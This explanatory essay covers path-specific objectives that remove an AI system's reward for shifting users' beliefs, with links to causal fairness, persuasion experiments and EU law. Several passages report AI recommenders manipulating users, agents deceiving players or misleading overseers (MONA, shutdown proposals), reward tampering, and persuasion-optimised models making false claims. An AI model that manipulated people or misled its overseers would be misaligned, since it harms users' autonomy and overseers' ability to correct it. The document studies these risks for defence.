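To score a possible action a, the designer chooses a default action ā and assumes a policy for the agent's later actions, normally the one the agent currently expects to follow. Fixing the later actions leaves a single decision to evaluate. The designer then blocks every arrow into Z from the agent's actions and from S, starting at the current step. The path-specific objective is the effect of a on total reward, relative to ā, along the arrows that remain:

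Objective(a) = Reward(a, Z(ā)) − Reward(ā)

Here Z(ā) is the course the delicate state would have taken under the default action. Proposition 1 of the paper states that the objective equals the first term apart from a constant, which is the reward under the default action. This constant is the same for every a, so it does not affect which action scores highest. So the agent is scored as if people's beliefs had evolved under the default action while everything else responded to what it actually did.

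An example with invented numbers shows why the arrows from S have to go as well. Suppose that the clicks a user gives next week are

Clicks = Visits × (2 + Belief)

The default item leads to one visit and leaves the belief at 0, which gives 2 clicks. A more exciting item leads to two visits and shifts the belief by 1 directly, and the extra visit shifts it by another 1. The total is 2 × (2 + 2) = 8 clicks. If we block only the direct arrow from item to belief, the belief still shifts by 1 through the extra visit, and the score is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6. If we also block the arrow from visits to belief, the score is 2 × (2 + 0) = 4. Subtracting the default item's 2 clicks gives an objective of 4 − 2 = 2, which credits the recommender for the extra visit but not for any change in the user's belief.

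Proposition 1 also states that the blocked diagram has no instrumental control incentive on Z. This follows from the graphical test, because no directed path leads from the action to Z in that diagram. The real world still contains such a path, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that the agent's incentives are those of the blocked model, because an agent that maximises the objective in the real world chooses the same actions as one that maximises ordinary reward in the blocked model.

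### Three ways to fill in the beliefs

The agent usually does something other than the default, so nobody observes Z(ā) directly and the designer has to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues offer three methods.

| Method | Beliefs used in the score | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would develop under a trusted policy | A good simulation of users and system |
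| State baseline | Those given by a rule for how beliefs normally change | Knowledge of their natural course |
| Fixed state | Those the user holds now | A record of current beliefs, and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. Suppose a user becomes more interested in politics as an election approaches, whatever the recommender does. A policy baseline might simulate how this interest would grow if the system showed random posts. A state baseline might add a fixed amount of interest each week, based on past elections. With a fixed state, the score for next month would be based on the user's interest today. The agent would then undervalue political posts when planning for next month, including posts the user would want for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

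Whichever method the designer uses, the estimate must not depend on anything the current action affects. Otherwise, the agent could raise its score by changing the estimate, and the incentive would return. In the extreme case, if the designer used the beliefs that the agent's behaviour actually produces, the objective would be the same as the ordinary reward.

All three methods assume that there is some way a person's beliefs would have developed without the agent's influence, which is debatable when the person uses a recommender every day.

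### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective in a very small world, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is slow, so it earns only a small reward. A person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
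|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person lands in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, which earns 10. The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state method, so it scores each plan as though the person will stay on the path. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, because the short way achieves nothing while someone is standing on it. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

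A direct penalty would also work in a case this simple. If barging lost the agent 11 points, the ordinary agent's plan would be worth −1, and the long way would be best. Farquhar and colleagues use this corrected reward only as a check, since the method is meant for cases in which nobody can write the penalty down. The path-specific agent scores 1 by the corrected reward, the best possible result, though it was trained without the penalty. Its low ordinary reward is intended, because that reward leaves out something the designers care about.

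Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it barges by accident and then deliberately takes the short way, since the person is already in the river. Its average reward rises to 1.43, while its average corrected reward falls to 0.9. They regard this ability to adapt as usually desirable. A recommender could similarly adapt to a user whose opinions had changed because of the news.

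However, the agent also takes advantage of changes that it caused itself, because each decision is scored from the present state of the world, however that state came about. The objective removes the reward for planning to shift a user's opinions, but a recommender that shifted them last month as a side effect can cater to the new opinions today and receive full credit for it.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

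Several earlier safety proposals are path-specific objectives with particular choices of delicate state and baseline. The frozen preference model, which Everitt and colleagues proposed for recommenders, is the closest to the problem of beliefs. The designer learns a model of the user's original opinions, freezes it, and rewards the system for the clicks that the model predicts, so later changes in the user's real opinions cannot affect the reward. This is the fixed-state method, and it works only if the predictions do not already include the effects of changed opinions, which they might if the designer trained the model on long histories of the same users.

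Carey describes a version with a different baseline that rewards the system for "hypothetical clicks". These are the clicks a user would give the chosen posts if they held the opinions they would have had after seeing inert posts, which change nobody's mind. The system still has an incentive to find posts the user would enjoy.

Other proposals concern reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that computes its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues fit these into their framework by treating that mechanism as the delicate state:

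- In current reward function optimisation, the agent evaluates future outcomes with the reward function it has now, which is a fixed-state method.
- Counterfactual reward uses the reward function that would have resulted from a default policy, which is a policy baseline.
- Decoupled approval, proposed by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues in 2020, has the agent take one action while the overseer rates another, drawn independently from the same policy. If the action taken corrupts the rating, the benefit goes to an unrelated action, so the corrupting action gains no special advantage. This is a policy baseline in which the trusted policy is the agent's own.

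David Krueger and colleagues designed another method, context swapping, for recommenders. It moves each system in a population to a different group of users at every step, so that a system does not immediately benefit from the changes it caused. But the systems return to the same users after a fixed number of steps, so the method weakens the incentive to change users without removing it.

These proposals all remove the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state but do not prevent it from changing that state by accident, so they assume the state is stable. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption. It is more plausible for a reward mechanism that engineers can isolate than for a person who reads the recommended posts.

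### Losing the credit but keeping the influence

Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting agent does not intend to affect the delicate state. Carey's account of intent makes this more precise by comparing the agent's choice with a worse alternative in two ways. Suppose item S gets 7 clicks, 6 of them from the belief shift it causes, and item H gets 3. If H came with the same belief shift, it would get 9 clicks, at least as many as S. If S lost its belief shift, it would get 1 click, no more than H. By either comparison, the belief shift is the reason for choosing S, so an ordinary agent intends to shift the belief when it shows S.

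An agent can lack this intent and still cause the same shift. Suppose S earned 4 clicks directly instead of 1. With the belief path blocked, S would score 4 and H would score 3, so the path-specific agent would show S. The user's belief would shift by 2 units, as it would with an ordinary recommender. Carey gives a realistic version, in which the videos that change a user's preferences are also ones the user would have clicked on anyway.

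Carey defines an impact incentive, which exists if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graphical test requires only that the decision affects both the variable and some utility. It does not require a path from the variable to the utility. A path-specific objective leaves both effects in place, so it can remove the instrumental control incentive on a user's beliefs while an impact incentive remains. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, preferences drift in this way.

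The main alternative, an impact measure, subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the delicate state moves away from a baseline. This limits side effects, but it makes the reward depend on the person's beliefs, which creates a new instrumental control incentive. A recommender with such a penalty is rewarded for keeping users' opinions near the baseline, so it could discourage a user from developing an interest they would have discovered on their own.

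Carey thinks the choice between a path-specific objective and an impact measure depends on what the designer is worried about. A path-specific objective suits a designer who worries that the system will deliberately reshape its users, because it still lets users change for other reasons. An impact measure suits a designer who knows what state they want and wants the system to defend it, for example by having a recommender suppress posts by political groups trying to radicalise its users.

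The same indifference can leave people uninformed. In one proposal for controlling AI systems, the agent ignores any benefit from influencing whether its overseer tells it to shut down. Carey classifies this as a kind of path-specific objective and finds that the agent has no incentive to manipulate the overseer, but also no incentive to inform the overseer properly. By the same logic, a path-specific objective that covers all of a user's beliefs would not count what the system gains by correcting a false one.

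### The choice of diagram

Whether an agent has an instrumental control incentive can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, a standard method in which a system learns to estimate the future reward of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is drawn as an agent that maximises reward, the path from its action to the reward runs through the next state of the world, so it has an instrumental control incentive on that state. One can instead draw only the part that picks the highest estimate. The utility is then the estimate, which depends on the present state and the action, so the next state is a side effect.

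The program behaves identically in both cases, and its influence on the next state may be just as effective at earning reward. A developer could make this mistake by rewarding a recommender for "predicted clicks". If the predictor learned from clicks that resulted from changed opinions, the path through users' opinions would be missing from the diagram. Finding no incentive in the diagram is therefore reassuring only if the diagram includes the process that shaped the objective.

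A sequence of decisions complicates the analysis further, because an incentive at one step can depend on what the agent does at another. The agent may benefit from shifting a user's taste only if later posts cater to the new taste. Carey shows that the graphical test still works in one direction. If a designer treats every other decision as a chance node and finds no suitable path, there is no incentive, whatever policy those other decisions follow. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) proposes causal games to extend the analysis to multiple agents and decisions.

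### Extensions from 2023 to 2026

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applied a path-specific objective to games in which one player can deceive another. During training, the experimenters removed the first player's influence on the second player's decision. In a war game, the first player learned to play without deception. In another game, the second player had to bet on the value of a hidden variable and depended on the first for information about it. Here, removing the influence blocked honest communication as well as deception. The second player had no information and the first had no way to affect its own reward, so every policy was optimal and neither player learned anything.

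*MONA* (2025) limits how far ahead an agent's incentives extend, without singling out a delicate state. Its training method rewards each action only for immediate results and for the approval of an overseer, who can consider long-term consequences. The paper compares this agent with an ordinary one using Everitt and colleagues' graphical test. The ordinary agent has a control incentive on the current and all later states and rewards, while the MONA agent has one only on the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to spend several steps influencing a user or overseer for a later payoff. But within a single step, its action can affect approval through the state, so if the state includes the overseer's current beliefs, the agent can still gain by misleading them.

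A recent proposal for language models resembles path-specific fairness more closely, because it limits how a person affects the system. Models often agree with a confident user even when their internal belief has not changed. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, want a model's reports to ignore pressure, phrasing and prestige but still respond to evidence. In their tests, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence or pressure depending only on the source's stated reliability, so a model cannot succeed by always or never giving way.

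Their method needs no further training. Its reference is the report that the same model would give in a context without the pressure, which plays the same role as a default action. They could control either a report's answer or its caveats with little effect on the other, but had weaker control over the confidence the report expressed. The method protects users from flattery in what the model tells them, while a path-specific objective concerns what the model gains when users believe it.

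## Which influences on a person's beliefs should be allowed?

A path-specific objective that excludes all effects through a user's beliefs gives an AI system no credit for deceiving the user or for correcting the user's mistakes. To treat the two differently, a designer has to decide which ways of influencing beliefs are acceptable. Fairness researchers face a similar decision when they choose which causal paths from race or gender to allow, and they have developed a vocabulary for it.

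### Resolving variables

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Its example is department choice, which explains the gender gap in the Berkeley admissions case. If department choice is resolving, the path from gender through department choice to admission is acceptable, but a direct path from gender to admission is not.

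A variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if it is not resolving and a directed path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. This approach requires labeling only the variables. Kilbertus and colleagues consider judging every path separately more comprehensive but tedious in practice.

Even after people agree on the labels, data alone cannot generally show whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two sets of equations that generate identical data. In one, the attribute affects a resolving variable, which affects the outcome, and the most accurate predictor needs only the resolving variable. In the other, the attribute affects the outcome directly, and the most accurate predictor combines the attribute with another feature. The two predictors' outputs match for every person, but only the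 predictor that uses the attribute exhibits unresolved discrimination. Similarly, a recommender's click records don't show whether users changed their minds because of evidence or for some other reason.

### What to do with a path nobody has labelled

Suppose a résumé screener uses education, which the employer has labelled resolving, and hobbies, which nobody has labelled. Gender influences both. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every path from gender is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it, so the path through hobbies is suspect. On the benevolent viewpoint, every path is allowed unless it runs through a proxy, such as the applicant's name, so the path through hobbies is fine. Forgetting a label can therefore block a legitimate path under the skeptic viewpoint, but let discrimination through under the benevolent one.

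Path-specific objectives apply the benevolent default to the world in general and the sceptical default to beliefs and preferences. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to benefit from influencing anything outside the delicate state, but nothing inside it. In their recommender simulation, they put users' preferences in the delicate state but left out users' loyalty to the service, assuming that building loyalty through good service is acceptable. A resolving variable for beliefs would be an exception to the sceptical default.

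A resolving variable may itself reflect an earlier injustice. If schools had steered girls away from the mathematics that some departments required, that treatment would affect the admission figures through department choice, and labelling department choice as resolving would excuse the result. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe real cases in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses calls to the child abuse hotline to estimate the risk that a child is being mistreated. People there report non-white families at a much higher rate than white ones, though the calls might look like a legitimate input. Another system predicted patients' health spending from their spending the previous year, which was lower for African Americans.

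A university could reasonably argue that it shouldn't have to pay for a remedy because it isn't responsible for what schools did, but that doesn't make the path fair. The objection also applies to beliefs. A user may ask for more videos about a conspiracy theory because last month's recommendations made it seem plausible. Treating the request as a resolving variable would excuse the influence of those recommendations.

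### True facts chosen to mislead

True evidence is the most natural candidate for a resolving variable, because there seems to be little wrong with an article that changes someone's mind only by giving them accurate information. But accurate information can also be used to manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes.

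Selecting which true facts a person hears can strongly shift their beliefs. Suppose there are ten true facts about a policy. Each of the five favourable ones doubles a person's odds that the policy works, and each of the five unfavourable ones halves them. A person who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after hearing all ten, but will be at 32 to 1, a probability of 97%, after hearing only the favourable five. In the second case, the person has heard only true facts and responded to each as they should if nobody had selected them.

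The selection of facts can be wrong even when the speaker is sincere. In an example from *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023), Anna argues with Bob about abortion and believes her own conclusion. She deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against it, because she thinks he would be mistaken to do so. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it disrespects Bob's consent and his autonomy as a thinker.

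On Breakey's account, giving priority to the strongest arguments is not manipulation, since nobody can mention everything, but this excuse weakens as a conversation gets longer. Leaving things out also isn't rational manipulation if the listener has a compelling reason to expect it, as when the speaker is selling a product or a court has told jurors that it excludes some kinds of evidence.

Evidence could therefore serve as a resolving variable only if the way the system selects it is also acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) summarises the philosopher Moti Gorin's view that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This suggests testing whether the system would have presented the same facts if the opposite conclusion had served its goal. The person who mentions plane crashes fails this test because he would have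 quoted safety statistics if he had wanted you to board the plane. A designer can state the test causally by requiring that the system's goal not affect which evidence it selects.

### Experiments on persuasion with information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens when AI systems persuade through information. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models which position to argue for and randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies. They measured the effect of a conversation as the difference in final agreement between these participants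 and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Presenting facts and evidence was the most successful strategy. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on political persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

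Hackenburg and colleagues also counted checkable claims. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained for general use.

An automated fact-checker, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The table shows the effects of four other changes, in percentage points.

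| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models choose the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open-source models learn to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| One model uses fabricated information, compared with the ordinary information strategy | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

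The change in the table's top row most resembles the agents that path-specific objectives are meant for. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion, generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. Selecting for belief change produced more false claims, although nobody asked for them. In the bottom row, adding more false claims did not increase persuasion, which suggests that they were a by-product of the persuasion and not its cause.

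These results suggest that information in general should not be a resolving variable. Much of the persuasive effect seems to come through information, so an objective that allowed that path would leave much of the incentive to persuade in place. It would also reward a system for making more claims, and in these experiments claims were often less accurate when there were more of them. Allowing only accurate claims would exclude falsehoods, but a system could still select the facts that favor one side. The models in these experiments argued for assigned positions, so they would fail the test of presenting the same facts for the opposite conclusion.

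### Reasons that a person can inspect

Perhaps the acceptable paths are those that a person can see and evaluate. An influential account of manipulation supports this idea. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily notice. If being hidden is what makes influence manipulative, arguments made openly should be acceptable.

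The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases that make manipulation hard to define. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually obvious to the target, but most people would call them manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking may give people no new reason to quit, but they don't seem manipulative. Some philosophers define manipulation as a kind of trickery, which covers lies and misplaced guilt but not nagging. Others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging but not lies. No definition is generally accepted.

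Breakey's example is a hard case too, because Bob can inspect every reason Anna gives him but not the ones she leaves out. Volume is another difficulty. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with humans, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, and the systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Making them write at human speed and length cut this to about 12 and removed their advantage over debaters the researchers had coached.

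Listeners seemed largely unable to evaluate what they read. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some of the effect on attitudes also lasted. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Being able to inspect a system's reasons in principle is therefore a weak safeguard if the system produces them faster than anyone can check them.

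It is also hard to measure whether an influence is hidden. Carroll and colleagues note that users may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking them whether it changed them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions of manipulation for lawmakers, treats covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

### Requests and consent

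A resolving variable has to lie on a path from the system's action to the person's belief, as evidence and reasons do. Requests and consent come before the action, so they are not on any such path, but they can still change which paths are acceptable. Someone who asks a recommender to help them learn more mathematics, an example from Carroll and colleagues, makes acceptable an influence they might otherwise resent. The designer then needs labels that depend on what the person asked for.

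People who ask for advice on a subject have not thereby agreed to advice that serves someone else's goal. Yet in work by Shen and colleagues, AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) builds on that work and tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics.

Requiring informed consent would also cover motives. Carroll and colleagues hold that a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. Under Breakey's similar "sunlight test", a practice fails if it would stop working once the person understood it. Requiring informed consent rules out Anna's omissions and the adviser's hidden incentive, which makes it the strongest of the four candidates.

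Consent is hardest to rely on when the system itself has influenced it. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, but they disagree about what counts as manipulation. Patients may be more likely to choose an operation if a surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, so even a truthful request for consent can influence the answer. A recommender has more opportunities than a surgeon to influence the answer, because it can influence a person for months before they are asked.

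Carroll and colleagues consider asking users in advance how much time they want to spend on a platform, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking in advance is safer if the system has not yet influenced the users much. If the system were rewarded for later approval, it would have an incentive to change users so that they approve.

Every way of presenting information influences people somehow, but some ways are still better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car. Jones cannot avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Path-specific objectives rely on the same distinction, since they allow unavoidable influence but remove the reward for using it.

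### Separating good influence from bad

Once the labels exist, a system still has to remove the unacceptable influence without removing the acceptable kind. Kilbertus and colleagues show that this can require knowing the protected attribute. Their argument uses linear equations, and the earlier hiring example can illustrate it if we add an interview. Gender is again 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, U and V are personal noise, and experience is a resolving variable:

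Experience = 4 + 2 × Gender + U

Interview = Experience + 3 × Gender + V

Score = a × Experience + b × Interview

Interviewers give men three extra points, and the employer chooses the weights a and b. Substituting the interview equation into the score gives

Score = (a + b) × Experience + 3b × Gender + b × V

With experience held fixed, being a man still adds 3b points, which is the unresolved influence. If the employer knows each applicant's gender, it can remove this influence by subtracting 3b × Gender. The score then keeps the effect of experience and V, which represents how well the applicant interviewed on their own merits.

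If the employer does not know gender, it can make 3b equal zero only by setting b to zero and ignoring the interview. This also cuts the path from gender through experience and the interview to the score, even though experience resolves that path. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that, in general, a predictor without access to the attribute cannot adjust for unresolved influence without also removing resolved influence. In this linear example, the employer could compensate by increasing the weight on experience. But it could not recover V, so applicants with equal experience would get the same score however well they interviewed.

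A system that never measures beliefs has a similar problem. In the earlier recommender example, item S earned 1 click directly and another 6 by shifting the user's belief. Suppose item T also earns 1 click directly and 6 through a belief, but shifts the belief with accurate and fairly selected evidence. A developer who records only clicks sees 7 clicks for each item. Rewarding all clicks scores both items at 7, while blocking every effect that passes through beliefs scores both at 1. To score T at 7 and S at 1, the developer would need to know how far each item shifted the belief and by what route.

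The parallel is not exact, because gender is a cause of the employer's decision while the belief is an effect of the recommender's. But in both cases, subtracting an influence requires an estimate of its size. The recommender itself does not need to observe the beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a designer can still compute the objective if they know the part of the delicate state that the agent cannot observe. Needing to know users' beliefs conflicts with privacy, since a company that avoids collecting this information cannot tell which persuasion it would accept.

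### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European law has already drawn a line. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits an AI system if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They cause someone to take a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.
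- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The European Commission explains how to apply the bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines distinguish "lawful persuasion" from material distortion of behaviour, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

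Article 5 takes what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, since it permits every influence except those that run through the listed techniques. Its protection is also narrower than that of a path-specific objective, because it concerns only harmful decisions. A chatbot that shifts someone's political opinions without leading to a harmful decision would probably not violate it. Judging whether a person made a decision they "would not otherwise have taken" requires a counterfactual comparison, much as a path-specific objective requires a baseline.

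The Act is stricter in one respect, though, because its ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A path-specific objective removes only an agent's incentive to change beliefs, so a developer who used one could still break the law if the system distorted users' behaviour as a side effect and the ban's other conditions were met.

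### Who should choose the labels

The developer usually chooses the labels, and some of these choices do not look like moral decisions. Carroll and colleagues point out that both the delicate state and the baseline contain hidden value judgements. If users would have become more polarised without the recommender, developers who build that trend into the baseline are treating polarisation as natural. "Without the recommender" could also mean random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. The measured effect of the system depends on which of these is used, and a company that profits from engagement has an interest in that choice.

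Users have a stronger claim to decide what may influence them, at least for requests that mainly concern themselves, such as learning mathematics. They are less well placed to judge influence that they cannot detect or that affects other people. If a chatbot sways thousands of voters, the losing side has a legitimate complaint even if every voter agreed to the conversation.

Regulators can act for people who were not part of the conversation, and courts already do something similar when they decide whether a hiring criterion is a business necessity. But existing rules leave much undecided. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 5 requires a separate assessment of each case and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The most defensible arrangement may be for public rules to set outer limits and for users to choose within them.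 Developers would then have to publish their labels and baselines so that others could challenge them. Carroll and colleagues similarly recommend audits and more democratic control of AI systems alongside technical work.

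## Can blocked influence return through proxies?

If an employer deletes gender from its data, its screener may respond to applicants' names instead, and once the names are gone, to their hobbies. Names and hobbies are proxies, variables that correlate with another variable closely enough to carry its influence after the employer removes it. Path-specific objectives have a related weakness. A recommender that gets no credit for changing a user's measured beliefs may still get credit for changing something correlated with them.

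### Proxy discrimination and its linear repair

Kilbertus and colleagues focus on proxies partly for a practical reason. Nobody can run an experiment that changes a person's race or gender, and it is hard even to say what such a change would involve, but an experimenter can easily change the name on a résumé. They therefore define discrimination by an intervention on the proxy. With Pr for probability, a predictor R exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

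Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. The protected attribute may still affect the prediction by routes that avoid the proxy, in line with the benevolent viewpoint.

In a linear model, the definition leads directly to a repair. Suppose that an attribute A affects both the proxy P and a feature X, that P also affects X, and that the predictor can use both P and X:

X = aA + bP + noise

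R = λ₁P + λ₂X

Setting the proxy to p and substituting the first equation into the second gives

R = (λ₁ + λ₂b)p + λ₂(aA + noise)

The prediction is independent of p only if λ₁ = −λ₂b, which leaves R = λ₂(X − bP). The predictor can therefore use the feature X only after subtracting the proxy's contribution, bP.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an assessor grades work samples and can see the applicants' names. Gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and half the applicants are men. Name is 1 if the name reads as male and 0 otherwise, and it matches gender for 90% of applicants.

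Grade = 2 × Gender + 3 × Name + noise

Men's grades are two points higher because they have more experience on average, and the assessor adds three points for a male name.

Hiding the names from the screener and scoring applicants on their grades does not solve the problem, because the assessor already used the names when grading. A woman who changed only her name would still gain three points. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that withholding the proxy is enough if no directed path runs from it to any feature, but here a path runs from the name to the grade.

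Another possible correction, subtracting the difference in average grade between male and other names, would turn a male name into a disadvantage. Applicants with male names average 2 × 0.9 + 3 = 4.8, and the others average 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The difference of 4.6 includes the assessor's three points, but also 1.6 points that arise because most applicants with male names are men with more experience.

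| Score | Effect of changing only the name to a male one |
|---|---|
| Grade, with the name withheld | +3 |
| Grade − 4.6 × Name | −1.6 |
| Grade − 3 × Name | 0 |

The ordinary regression of X on P gives the right correction only if A does not affect X and P separately. An employer that records gender could find the right correction here by comparing applicants of the same gender who have different names. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that direct causal effects are generally hard to estimate and that the repair also depends on the form of the equations. The repair also requires the proxy itself, so an employer that has discarded the names can no longer subtract their effect.

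### Hiring with the names removed

A large language model has no single coefficient that an employer could look up and cancel, and a résumé contains many weak proxies. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much these proxies reveal. They generated 100 neutral résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 40 variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Work experience and skills stayed the same, and none of the jobs required a particular language.

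The models they tested identified the intended groups almost perfectly. On the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. For one model, Tan and colleagues then tested how much each kind of detail contributed. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. Gender took a combination:

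| Details on the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.980 |

The details also affected decisions. Across 18 models, the gap between the most and least favoured groups averaged six to seven percentage points, both when a model compared each variant with the neutral résumé and when it scored all the candidates for a shortlist. Résumés associated with Chinese men most often came top, and those associated with Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last. Some activities might signal useful skills, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested when the résumés differed only in the stated language. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so their figures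 show how vulnerable the models are but are not estimates of discrimination in real hiring.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a different defence: telling the model not to discriminate. In simple tests, such instructions reduced racial and gender bias to almost nothing. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the same instructions against bias, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

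Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and gave each candidate an affiliation with either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The models' written reasoning gave no hint of this kind of bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which one model's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

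Karvonen and Marks did reduce the bias by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups, such as Black and white people. The difference between these averages gives a direction that represents race. While the model processed a résumé, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two averages, at every layer. They did the same for gender. The remaining bias was usually below one percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

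Karvonen and Marks found the directions using separate synthetic texts with no college affiliations, and the correction still worked on the college test. This is their best evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to something else, such as the colleges' prestige. It also suggests why the method succeeded where anonymisation failed. Many proxies can lead to the same internal representation of race, so neutralising that representation can block proxies that nobody thought to list. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and usually lacked detailed job descriptions.

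Tan and colleagues found that models drawing up shortlists ranked men above women in every ethnic group, while Karvonen and Marks found a consistent preference for women. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the models, the jobs or the prompts. But both studies show that models can respond to a protected attribute after an employer has removed the obvious signs of it.

### Erasing an attribute from a model's representations

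Neutralising one direction may leave traces of an attribute elsewhere in a model. Researchers have tried for years to remove attributes completely from learned representations, the lists of numbers that models use to encode text. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an adversary to predict an attribute from the representation, while training the rest of the model to make the adversary fail. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance. They then trained a new classifier on the same encoded sentences, and it did substantially better.

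Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues later found in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited* that such classifiers generalise poorly to new samples and to other kinds of text. Some of the apparent leakage therefore came from quirks of the classifiers' training data.

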